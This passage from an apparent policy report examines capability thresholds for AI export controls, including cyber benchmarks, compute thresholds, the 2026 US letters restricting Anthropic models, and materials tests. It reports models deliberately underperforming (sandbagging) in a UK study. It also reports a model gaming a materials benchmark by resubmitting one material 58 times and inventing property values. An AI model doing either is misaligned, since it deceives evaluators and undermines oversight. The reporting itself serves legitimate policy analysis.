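Whether a control list covered Kimi K3 would depend on which of the two tests it used. An entry for models that achieve arbitrary code execution on at least one ExploitBench task would exclude it, whereas an entry for models that complete the network at least once in ten attempts would include it. Only one of Kimi K3's attempts succeeded, however, and another ten could easily produce no successes. The institutes did not have to choose between the tests because they were not applying a threshold. They mainly found that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models and ahead of GLM-5.2. That ranking is useful to a government that wants to know how far China has advanced,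 but an exporter cannot use it to tell whether a product needs a licence.

### Why a model has more than one score

A model's score depends on how hard the tester tries, much more than a lathe's measured repeatability does. In an early 2026 study of the same 32-step network and another simulated target, the UK institute found that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved models' results by up to 59%. This took no extra skill from the tester, only more tokens, and the gains had not levelled off. Developers can also miss easier improvements. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answered or taking the best of several attempts.

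OpenAI treats any one test result as a lower bound on what users may later achieve. Its evaluators use the best available tools and a version of the model that rarely refuses. This is sensible for safety, but the tested version may never be sold. The American rule of rating computers as shipped would understate the risk of a model with downloadable weights, because buyers can remove its safeguards and train it further.

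Models can also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A model might do this because its developer wants to avoid a rule, or because training has taught it that high scores lead to restrictions. In a 2025 test by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, one team trained some models to hide their abilities, and another team could not reliably tell which ones they were. A little further training, even on a single correct example, restored the hidden performance. But it sometimes improved honest models too, so an evaluator who sees a score jump after such training can't be sure that the model had been hiding anything.

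Leaked test items raise scores. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of software repair, after finding that leading models could reproduce parts of some problems or solutions from memory. The effect can be small. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached leaked answers to 11 of 1,266 web research questions, and correcting for them changed its score by less than a percentage point. ExploitBench is exposed to the same problem because it is public and uses flaws that experts have already documented. A government could keep its test secret, but then exporters could not run it themselves, and the Hugging Face break-in showed that secrecy may not be enough.

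A test also can't distinguish a model from stronger ones once that model reaches the maximum score. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to JOPR, less than six weeks after the institutes published Kimi K3's score of 32%. Even a perfect score could not show whether Astra met OpenAI's Critical threshold, because the threshold requires success against many well-protected systems and ExploitBench covers only one piece of software. Models are also starting to complete the 32-step network. AppSec Adventures reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first to do so, in three of ten attempts. By the summer, four publicly released models had completed it.

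A saturated test can still support a legal threshold. The 5-metre limit for deep-hole drilling machines applies equally to a machine that reaches 6 metres and one that reaches 60. Saturation becomes a problem when governments want to raise the threshold, as they did with computers, and the test has no higher scores to set it at.

### Attempts at a common scale

Evaluators have tried to replace separate test scores with a single scale on which models take longer to reach the top. Lawmakers have often instead counted the computation used in training, which is easier to calculate but a poorer measure of what a model can do.

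METR's measure, the task time horizon, uses human working time. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and records which ones a model completes. It then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In its first study, in March 2025, METR estimated a horizon of about 50 minutes for the best model and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The horizon for 80% success, which is more relevant to an engineer who needs reliability, was about a fifth as long.

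A time horizon in hours is easy to understand and has no upper limit in principle, but measuring it requires tasks long enough that the model fails some of them. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval was so wide because the model could do nearly everything in the test set. No customs authority could enforce a 20-hour limit with such an imprecise measurement. The horizon also depends on which people METR timed and which tasks it chose, so a horizon for software would not carry over to alloy design.

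Item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who sat different papers, takes another approach. It estimates a difficulty for each task and an ability for each model from the record of which models solved which tasks. In a simple version with the scale that UK AISI and CAISI use, the odds of success are:

odds = 10^((ability − difficulty)/400)

A model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. If its ability is 200 points above the task's difficulty, it succeeds 76% of the time, and at 400 points above, 91%. Evaluators can retire easy tasks and add harder ones without starting a new scale, as long as some models have attempted both.

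That makes it the more promising basis for a lasting threshold, but scores can shift when evaluators add tasks or models and refit the scale. A legal limit of, say, 1,800 points would need a set of reference tasks that someone keeps secret and unchanged. A single score also combines different skills. The institutes estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, while the other models' scores drew on more tasks and more kinds of attack. They gave Kimi K3 a wider margin of error for that reason, but the margin does not show whether the model is unusually good at something ExploitBench does not test.

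STREAM, which researchers published in 2025, is a standard for reporting tests related to chemical and biological weapons. Developers should explain why a test is relevant to a threat, how they built and marked it, which version of the model they used and how they elicited its best performance. They should also report the results with their uncertainty, a human or other baseline, and their conclusions. STREAM is similar to the technical notes in a machine tool entry, except that those notes set one test method for every builder, while STREAM covers only disclosure. Two laboratories could therefore follow it fully and report scores of 30% and 50% for the same model, but readers could see that one had allowed ten times as many tokens.

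## How have governments applied export controls to AI models so far?

The United States has tried twice to control exports of general-purpose AI models, and neither attempt used a published capability score. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set a numerical threshold for the computation used to train a model, not for the model's capabilities. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models because of their capabilities but published no threshold.

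### The AI Diffusion Rule: 10²⁶ operations

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created an export control entry, 4E091, for the weights of AI models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations (additions and multiplications). The bureau expected such training to take thousands of advanced chips and several months or more.

Technical notes explained how to count. In the simple network that the notes use as an example, each piece of training data takes six operations per weight. Two run the data through the model and four work out how to adjust the weight. The total is therefore:

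operations = 6 × N × D

N is the number of weights and D is the number of pieces of data. If a language model uses all of its 500 billion weights on each of 30 trillion tokens, training takes 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold. With 34 trillion tokens it takes 1.02 × 10²⁶, and the weights need a licence. Fine-tuning counts towards the total, but collecting and preparing the data does not.

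The notes also addressed a loophole in which a developer trains a large model, then uses its output to train a smaller model that inherits much of its ability. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were unpublished, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a private model and 3 × 10²⁵ to train a smaller one, with a fifth of the smaller model's training on the private model's output. Neither training run reaches the threshold, but the smaller model's total is at least 1.1 × 10²⁶, so its weights need a licence.

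The bureau would have applied a presumption of denial to licence applications, except for the United States and 18 other destinations, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Companies based in those places could use a licence exception if they met security conditions. The rule also covered models trained abroad on chips subject to American controls.

The rule put no new limits on remote use. The bureau would probably have refused a Brazilian company a copy of the weights for its own data centre, but the company's staff could have kept using the same model over the internet. The bureau considered a copy more dangerous because whoever has the weights can more easily remove the model's safeguards and can pass the weights on to anyone.

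### A threshold that could rise by itself

The entry did not cover models with published weights. The bureau knew of no such model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for the time being. Developers could also train an open model further without a licence, using up to 2.5 × 10²⁵ additional operations or a quarter of the training total, whichever was higher. The explanatory text published with the rule was inconsistent with it, giving the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵.

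A less noticed exclusion brought capability tests into the rule. A closed model needed no licence if its developer had trained it with fewer operations than it would take to train a model as capable as the best open one, "according to an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". If matching the best open model had taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations, closed models trained with fewer would have been exempt, which would in effect have tripled the threshold without a new rule. In the 1990s, each increase in the American limit on computers had needed a new decision.

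This made foreign availability part of the entry itself, since a buyer has little reason to steal a closed model that is weaker than a freely available one. It was also difficult to apply, because someone had to combine benchmarks into a ranking, choose the best open model and estimate how many operations an equally capable model would need. The rule named no benchmarks. Exporters could rely on the bureau's guidance or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute (the forerunner of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) and the Department of Energy, or ask the bureau for a classification.

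An aggregate score can also obscure a model's ability in a particular field. A closed model that scored below the best open model on general tests might still have been much better at designing rocket engines, and this exclusion could have exempted it from control.

### For and against counting computation

The bureau called training computation a "reasonable proxy" for performance. It cited research showing that performance depends largely on the number of weights, the amount of data and the computation used, and that more computation generally produces a better model if the design stays the same. Developers also set a computing budget before they start training, so they can tell then whether a model will need a licence. The amount of computation doesn't depend on how hard a tester tries, and a model can't lower it by underperforming on purpose.

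The bureau chose 10²⁶ partly because weights of models below that level were already stored around the world and foreign suppliers had comparable models, so a lower threshold would have achieved little. It also said government experts agreed that the next generation of models would make dangerous activities significantly easier. The rule included no test results to support this judgement about capability.

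The main weakness is the condition that the design stays the same. Developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation, and the bureau acknowledged that closed developers had unpublished methods of doing so. Two models trained with 10²⁶ operations a couple of years apart could therefore differ greatly in ability. A count of training operations also leaves out the computing power that customers use later, and the UK institute's cyber tests showed that a larger token budget alone can raise a model's results substantially.

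Training computation is an even poorer guide to ability in a particular field. Training an alloy model with a billion weights on 100 billion pieces of data would take about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. That model might still do better on alloy problems than a chatbot that exceeds the threshold.

Enforcement is also difficult because an official cannot determine the number of training operations from a model's finished weights, whereas they could check a lathe's stated repeatability by testing it. The official would need the developer's records, and possibly those of any company whose model had supplied training data.

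The bureau said that it would consider better measures if any became available. It never found out how well this one worked, because the new administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, when exporters were due to start complying with most of it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests at the time from industry and American allies.

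### The June 2026 letters

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between AI developers and the government on new models. A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The public had Fable 5 for a little over three days, by the count in Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S.*

On 12 June Anthropic received a letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to a customer's later court complaint, described in *'Way out of line'* (Hale, 2026), the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not separate foreign from American users that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

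Mayer Brown reports that the letter came after an American company warned officials. Researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards that kept users from the models' full cyber capabilities. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) identifies the company as Amazon. Anthropic replied that the same weakness affected models already on the market for months.

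The shutdown also cut off businesses and government users in allied countries, without warning or any contractual remedy, as Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity*. They conclude that countries without their own leading developers should hedge, partly by using models with downloadable weights.

A second letter, on 26 June, let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to listed "trusted partners", their foreign employees and its own foreign employees. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for them. The letter did not mention an exemption for Fable 5. On the same day, another developer said that at the government's request it was releasing its new models to a small group of partners first.

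The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. S&P Global (2026) calls the result of the negotiations a partial reversal, but Anthropic restored international access.

Officials acted on new information about the safeguards, and then made an exception for particular users. A capability score could not have explained these changes. There is no sign that either model became more capable between 9 and 12 June, or less capable by the end of the month. Officials would presumably not have acted if the models had lacked cyber ability, but a list entry based only on that ability would have required a licence from the day of release and still required one in July.

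### Is remote access an export?

Foreign customers could use Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by sending questions to Anthropic's computers and receiving answers, without the models' weights leaving the United States. The June letter treated that access as a "release" of controlled technology, and therefore as an export.

According to Mayer Brown, this departed from the Bureau of Industry and Security's own position. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Companies relied on those opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. The Diffusion Rule had not restricted remote access either.

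The argument for the government's position starts from the deemed export rule. Reddie observes that if access to a model works like access to technical knowledge, an export can occur even when the user and the model are both in the United States. The comparison is reasonable when a user asks how to make a controlled part and gets a correct answer. It is much weaker when the user asks the same model to summarise a contract, yet the June letter required a licence for both.

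Mayer Brown's lawyers also question whether a model counts as technology. Controlled technology has to be for some other item, and the letter did not name one. They believe the letter was the first time the department treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled item.

The letter gave two legal grounds:

- **Emerging technology.** The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
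- **Military intelligence.** Under the export regulations, the bureau can tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The second ground fits a tool that can find and exploit unknown software flaws, but it does not easily explain why the requirement also covered a Canadian lawyer in Toronto. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using these grounds to control access by every foreign person. Brian Egan, a former State Department legal adviser, discussed the "unprecedented" controls in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

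No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued the government on 23 June (Stanciuc, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). It had built its product on Fable 5 and asked the court to cancel the order. Its complaint argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to its law firm (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). The government could therefore make the same claim again, and another company could bring a new challenge.

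### The government's defence and the missing threshold

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the letter before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs in July. S&P Global reports that he would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, and that such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

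If so, capability tests may have contributed to the decision. But Kessler cited no tests or scores and did not say what result would have made a licence unnecessary, so another developer could not have used the letter to tell whether its own model was too capable.

Kessler also said that the State, Defense and Energy Departments had not reviewed the letter and did not have to. Those departments normally review licence applications, so the worldwide restriction went through fewer checks than an application to export a single controlled machine might. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing public rules that apply to everyone. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

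Mayer Brown's lawyers suggested a way to address some of this criticism. Once the government had identified the technical parameters of the models it was worried about, it could publish those parameters under 0Y521, the temporary holding classification, so that developers would know which thresholds concerned it.

That would be the closest thing yet to a capability threshold in an export control list, but it would not have been easy to write in June. An entry based on cyber ability might also have covered competitors' models whose safeguards still worked. An entry based on weak safeguards would have covered the older models that Anthropic said had the same problem, unless it also required a high level of ability. It would be better to combine the two conditions, as the quantum computer entry combines the number of qubits with error rates. But resistance to misuse is harder to measure than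 an error rate, because someone can find a new way around the safeguards at any time after the test.

### Voluntary testing and the November rule

After June the government relied mainly on cooperation. Under the executive order, developers could give officials access to a new model up to 30 days before its release and work with them to choose trusted partners. Park reports in *White House AI framework excludes open-weight models from federal security review* that the White House briefed companies on the finished testing framework on 4 August. The framework left out models with downloadable weights, as the Diffusion Rule had.

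The framework was voluntary, but Kessler told the July hearing that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow it. A developer that declined to take part would therefore risk a letter like Anthropic's. Kessler also expected the government to write more rules on releasing advanced models.

The rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security published on 19 November 2026 dealt with chips instead. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips could still rent them in data centres elsewhere. The bureau said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted to stop them from using remote computing to get around its limits on shipments. "Super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI, under another executive order.

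The new control requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide Chinese companies, or others that the rule covers, with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the score already used for individual chips. That corresponds to about 2,400 of Nvidia's A100 chips, or about 760 of the faster H100. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule counts data centres together if they are linked closely enough to work as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit just by dividing the chips between two buildings.

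The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products or videos, because the bureau does not consider them the same kind of threat. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. American companies operating in those five countries are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

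The bureau attached the licence to the chips, which largely avoided the question of whether remote access is itself an export. Moving the chips across a border, or changing their use after they arrive, can require a licence. But the bureau also made claims in the rule about the legality of earlier remote-access arrangements, claims that Morrison Foerster considers open to challenge.

The November rule removed the entry for model weights and did not replace it with a capability threshold. A developer can now calculate how much computing power a data centre may provide to a Chinese customer, but has no comparable figure for a model.

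Congress could settle part of the legal dispute. The Remote Access Security Act, which was pending in June 2026, would give the bureau explicit power to regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators thought the bureau lacked that power. This is plausible but not conclusive, since legislatures sometimes pass laws to confirm a power that an agency already claims. If the bill is still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The bill would settle whether the bureau can control access to a model, but it would not set how capable a model must be before controls apply.

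### China's controls on AI technology

China has controlled exports of some AI technology since August 2020, when two ministries revised its catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The revision added licence requirements for speech technologies and for methods of personalizing content recommendations based on users' data. At the time, the United States was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the American business of its video app TikTok, which relies on such recommendations. The new requirements gave the Chinese government a say in any sale that included TikTok's recommendation algorithm.

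The entries describe kinds of technology and set no performance threshold, so they can cover a recommendation method whether it predicts users' tastes well or badly. They also cover technology with commercial value, while the American measures focused on weapons and cyber attack. A test of dangerous capabilities would therefore be of little use in applying the entries.

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the United States and China have both shown that they can and will decide which countries may use their most advanced models. The evidence is more direct for the United States, whose government did cut off foreign users. Chinese companies have continued to publish the weights of some of their best models, and a licence has little effect once anyone can download them.

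## What could be measured in materials science?

Category 1 of the Wassenaar list, special materials, contains many limits that a laboratory can check by measuring a sample. The limits below come from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), which follows the Wassenaar text of December 2024. The Wassenaar Arrangement did not mention the two entries discussed here, on fibres and high-temperature alloys, when it announced its December 2025 changes.

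### Fibres and hot metals

The fibre entry limits stiffness and strength for a given weight:

| Fibre | Specific modulus (stiffness) above | Second condition |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon | 14.65 million metres | Specific tensile strength above 268,200 metres |
| Organic, except polyethylene | 12.7 million metres | Specific tensile strength above 235,000 metres |
| Inorganic, at least half silica | 2.54 million metres | Stays solid and intact up to at least 1,649°C |
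| Other inorganic | 5.6 million metres | Stays solid and intact up to at least 1,649°C |

The list gives stiffness and strength in metres because it divides a pressure, in newtons per square metre, by the fibre's weight per unit volume, in newtons per cubic metre. For strength, the result is the greatest length of fibre that could hang from one end without snapping under its own weight. A carbon fibre has to reach 268 kilometres to meet the list's threshold, while ordinary structural steel would snap at about 6 kilometres.

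A carbon fibre with a density of 1.8 grams per cubic centimetre weighs about 17,660 newtons per cubic metre. Multiplying that by the two limits gives a stiffness of 259 gigapascals and a breaking stress of 4.7 gigapascals, and the fibre needs a licence only if it exceeds both. A common commercial grade, at about 230 and 4.9 gigapascals, exceeds only the strength limit. Stiffer fibres allow long aircraft wings that bend little, and a lighter rocket motor case leaves more weight for fuel or payload.

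For metals in jet engines, the main problem is heat. A turbine disc spins for thousands of hours while hot, and under a steady load hot metal slowly stretches until it breaks. Stress-rupture life is the time that takes. Low-cycle fatigue life is the number of times the metal can be loaded and unloaded before it fails, which matters because every flight loads the disc and then releases it. An alloy in this table meets the limit if it passes either test:

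| Alloy | Lasts 10,000 hours or more at | Lasts 10,000 cycles or more at |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel | 650°C and 676 megapascals | 550°C and 1,095 megapascals |
| Niobium | 800°C and 400 megapascals | 700°C and 700 megapascals |
| Titanium | 450°C and 200 megapascals | 450°C and 400 megapascals |

A load of 676 megapascals is like hanging nearly 7 tonnes from a rod with a cross-section of one square centimetre. The nickel alloy has to carry this load at 650°C for 10,000 hours, or almost 14 months. Engineers usually estimate lives this long from shorter, hotter tests. One common rule, the Larson-Miller parameter, treats two tests at the same load as equivalent if they give the same value of T × (20 + log₁₀ t), where T is the temperature in kelvins and t is the time in hours. By that rule, 100 hours at about 734°C is equivalent to 10,000 hours at 650°C. The estimate fails if the metal breaks in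 a different way at the higher temperature.

The entry also requires that these alloys be made from listed powders, which manufacturers produce in a controlled environment by one of nine processes. Nickel powder for turbine parts must contain fewer than three large non-metallic specks per billion particles. An alloy that passes the 10,000-hour test but was cast from a melt falls outside this part of the entry.

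### Four claims about a model

An evaluation tied to one of these limits could test any of four claims:

- The model correctly predicts a property of a material that someone describes to it.
- The model proposes a new material that should meet the limit.
- The model gives a production route that works.
- The model has helped someone make a sample that meets the limit when a laboratory measures it.

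Each claim is harder to test than the one before, and is better evidence that a model could help an arms programme. Published tests cover predictions and proposals fairly well, but production routes only in part. No published test appears to compare how often people make a qualifying sample with a model's help and without it.

### Predicting a property

*FrontierMat* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models predict experimental results, using 330 multiple-choice problems from real research, including aerospace and nuclear fusion. Thirteen research groups took part, and some problems came from their unpublished work. In a typical problem, the model reads a description of an experiment without its result and picks the outcomes the study found. It scores half a point for picking only some of the correct options and nothing if it picks a wrong one.

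GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7%, the best result for a general-purpose model, and there were 129 problems that none of the five leading models solved. On problems with several correct options, 83% of the wrong answers that could be read included an outcome the study had not reported, so the models were better at identifying plausible outcomes than at predicting which ones occurred.

A small open-weight model scored highest, at 55.4%, although its lead over Astra is within the margin of error. It had scored 36.7% before the researchers trained it further, mostly on 2.1 million materials papers. The main part of that training took only about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, so the Diffusion Rule's limits would not have covered the model.

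*Benchmarking language models and agents for scientific reasoning in evolving materials laboratories* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models or versions of models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 200 tasks about aluminium alloys and high-entropy alloys after particular heat treatments. The tasks required actual values rather than a choice among options, which would give hints that a working engineer would not have. The models scored 92% to 99% when a question supplied the inputs for a calculation, but only 23% to 31% when they had to predict a value for a specific alloy in a specific condition.

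Typical predictions were wrong by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, depending on the model. For one aluminium alloy strengthened with ceramic particles, Astra correctly explained what the particles did but put the clusters of particles 0.5 micrometres apart, when the real distance was 6 micrometres. Even an error of 1.6 times would make predictions useless near a control threshold. The list has a limit of 415 megapascals for certain aluminium alloys at room temperature, and a model with that error could not tell an alloy at 300 megapascals from one at 480.

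Astra's answers were also inconsistent. Dong and colleagues asked it 19 questions three times each, and its answers to 12 of them differed by more than the error allowed for top marks. Literature search and calculation tools helped only a little. On 20 tasks that the models had failed, the tools raised Astra's score by 1.6 percentage points and Fable's by 4.2.

Models can avoid some of this guesswork by running physics simulations. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that runs complex simulations from start to finish. This ability could matter more for uplift than a better exam score, because people normally need training to use simulation software.

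### Proposing a material

Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* resembles a control list entry more closely than any other existing test. The company asked seven models to find new insulating materials for computer chips that met several limits at once, including a thermal conductivity above 20 watts per metre-kelvin, a dielectric constant below 10 and a minimum stiffness. An evaluator could replace those limits with the four conditions for tungsten alloys and use much the same method.

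The models found more than 500 previously unknown materials that met the limits in computer calculations. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, averaging four per run. The company also asked for a recipe for each material, but only one of the recipes was plausible. The company is still trying to make that material. GPT-5.6 Sol submitted 80 new materials, and 81% of them came with recipes so flawed that a reviewer would not try them. All of Kimi K3's recipes were that flawed. An AI model graded the recipes using criteria written by specialists. The tested models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so newer ones may do better.

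Some models also cheated. In one run, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times by describing larger and larger blocks of its repeating structure, and the checking software counted these as new. In another run, it invented thermal conductivity values. A government that counted proposed materials would need to check every one.

The gap between proposing materials and making them is not new. In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be good candidates for synthesis. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the results in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

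### Making it

On the same day as the GNoME announcement, researchers in Berkeley, California, reported that a robotic laboratory called A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Software chose the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and more software identified the products from how they scattered X-rays. Other chemists then re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The main problem was that the predictions often gave each metal its own place in the crystal, whereas in many real products the metals had probably mixed at random, forming compounds that were already known. The two arrangements can produce very similar X-ray patterns.

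van Tilborg, Pasca and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?*, took more care over this. The team, at the Paris company Altrove, tried to make eight oxides under the same 30 sets of conditions. A specialist checked every X-ray result by hand. One of the eight had a known disordered form and an unknown ordered one that the team could not tell apart, so the researchers left it out when they compared known and new materials.

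They then showed GPT-5.6 Sol two of the recipes for the same oxide and asked which had given the purer product. The model was right 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was right 78% of the time for oxides with published recipes and 62% of the time for oxides that nobody had reported making. The test covered so few materials that this difference could be due to chance.

The researchers also hid parts of the recipes to find out what the model was using. Without the name of the oxide or its ingredients, accuracy fell only to 68%. Without the temperatures, it fell by about 14 percentage points. So the model relied mostly on the rule that hotter firing gives a purer product, which is true of most of these oxides. The rule fails for some materials, and those may be the ones engineers most need help with.

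The model's advice was still useful at the start. In a simulated search, it ranked the recipes much better than chance before there were any results, when a standard statistical method had no data to use. The statistical method caught up by the second round of three experiments, so the model would have saved a team with a working furnace perhaps a few days. Of these tests, only this one compares a model's judgement of production routes with real samples, but the model chose between recipes that people had written and did not have to write its own.

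### Why know-how is scarce

The composition of an alloy is often public, or a buyer can find it by analysing a sample. The heating, cooling and cleaning that give the alloy its strength are harder to work out. Xinhua's *Scientists create "super alloy" that rewrites century of alloy design* (2026) reports that researchers heated an alloy of titanium, hafnium, tantalum, niobium and zirconium more slowly and at lower temperatures than usual, and that it was twice as strong as the same alloy made conventionally. If a model had proposed those five metals in the right proportions, an engineer would still have needed the heating process to get that strength.

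Carbon fibre is similar. Manufacturers make it by heating a polymer fibre while stretching it, and the stretching equipment is itself on the control list. A company learns the right tension and temperature for its production line through years of failed batches, and has good reason to keep those settings secret.

Secrecy also makes this knowledge hard to test. An evaluator needs correct answers to mark against, and the companies that have them will not share them. Published recipes are a poor substitute. Van Tilborg and colleagues point out that these recipes rarely report purity and almost never report failures, and that a model may have seen them in training. A high score could then mean that the model remembers a paper, which would not help someone make a material that no paper describes. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (2026) finds a "huge gap"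 in what researchers know about how well models handle synthesis, and proposes starting with expert-written questions and building up to real experiments.

### A blind test with solder

A government could use an unlisted material to test whether a model helps people make a qualifying sample. Solder, the tin alloy that joins electronic components, would be a good substitute for the nickel alloys. Metals creep, or slowly stretch under load, when they are hot relative to their melting points. Measured from absolute zero, room temperature is about 60% of the melting point of common solder, and 650°C is a little under 60% of the melting point of a typical nickel alloy. Solder at room temperature therefore stretches and breaks much as a nickel alloy does in an engine, and anyone can melt it on a hotplate.

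The test could work like this:

1. Professional metallurgists find a load at which ordinary solder breaks well before 100 hours but a carefully made alloy lasts longer. The 100 hours become the limit.
2. The organisers recruit 80 pairs of engineering graduates and randomly give half of them the model. The others get the internet without AI tools.
3. Every pair has four weeks, the same metals and the same equipment, and submits three samples.
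4. A separate laboratory, which sees only code numbers, measures how long each sample lasts. It also checks the composition, in case someone has bought a sample.
5. The organisers compare the share of pairs in each group that met the limit.

The organisers should also save the model's predictions, proposed alloys and instructions. If the pairs with the model did no better, they could then see whether it had suggested bad alloys or good ones with unworkable instructions.

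A trial with too few pairs could easily miss even a very large effect. If the model raised the success rate from 20% to 50%, a trial with 40 pairs in each group would have about an 80% chance of detecting the increase. With 20 pairs in each group, even a result of exactly 4 successes against 10 would not pass the usual test of statistical significance.

Nobody has published a price for such a trial, but a rough estimate is about $1.2 million before equipment and supervision. Discovered Materials says that a laboratory experiment often costs hundreds of dollars. At $300 each, ten attempts by each of 80 pairs would cost $240,000, and paying the 160 people $1,500 a week for four weeks would add $960,000. Robots could reduce the wage bill, and Texas A&M University's *Texas A&M to create AI-powered foundry for faster alloy discovery* (2026) announces a $2 million grant for an automated laboratory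 to develop and test metals. But a trial with robots would measure how well a model runs a robotic laboratory, which most buyers do not have.

The delay is a bigger problem than the cost. With 20 testing machines, measuring 240 samples for up to 100 hours each would take about 50 days. That and the four weeks of laboratory work would give a developer enough time to release a new model. A test at the real limit for nickel would take at least 14 months, and by then the model being tested could be several versions out of date.

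Solder also leaves out much of what makes engine alloys difficult, such as producing clean powder and pressing it into a disc without flaws. A model could help graduates with solder but not with nickel alloys, or the reverse. A state missile programme employs metallurgists, and a result for graduates would be weak evidence of how much a model would help them. A trial with experienced metallurgists would be more relevant to export controls but more expensive, and there may not be 160 of them willing to spend a month on it.

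Making one sample that passes is still a long way from production. A manufacturer needs the thousandth spool of fibre to be as stiff as the first, and learning to do that takes much longer than four weeks.

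## What could be measured in aerospace?

Aerospace controls set limits for finished rockets and aircraft as well as for materials such as alloys and fibres. The most important limit comes from the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). A complete rocket or uncrewed aircraft belongs to Category I, the regime's most sensitive class, if it can carry a payload of at least 500 kilograms to a range of at least 300 kilometres. The entries in the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) apply equally to ballistic missiles, satellite launchers and research rockets.

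MTCR member governments have agreed on a strong presumption against exporting Category I items, whatever the buyer's purpose. For now they allow no exports of the factories that make these items, according to the US government's MTCR handbook (2017).

The usual explanation for the two numbers is that a simple nuclear warhead weighed about 500 kilograms, and that missiles became strategically important at a range of roughly 300 kilometres in the regions that worried the seven founding states. The founders started with a particular harm and chose measurements to match it. In 1993 the members extended the regime to missiles for chemical and biological weapons, which can be much lighter than nuclear warheads. A second entry now covers rockets and uncrewed aircraft that can reach 300 kilometres with any payload, although governments have more freedom to approve these exports.

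The Category I limit dates from 1987 and has lasted longer than every formula for computers and chips. The March 2024 edition of the whole list marks only one agreed change, to the entry on maraging steel, a very strong alloy. The computer limits rose with the technology, but this one depends on the damage a missile can do, and improvements in rockets do not make a city 300 kilometres from a launch site any safer.

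### Trading payload for range

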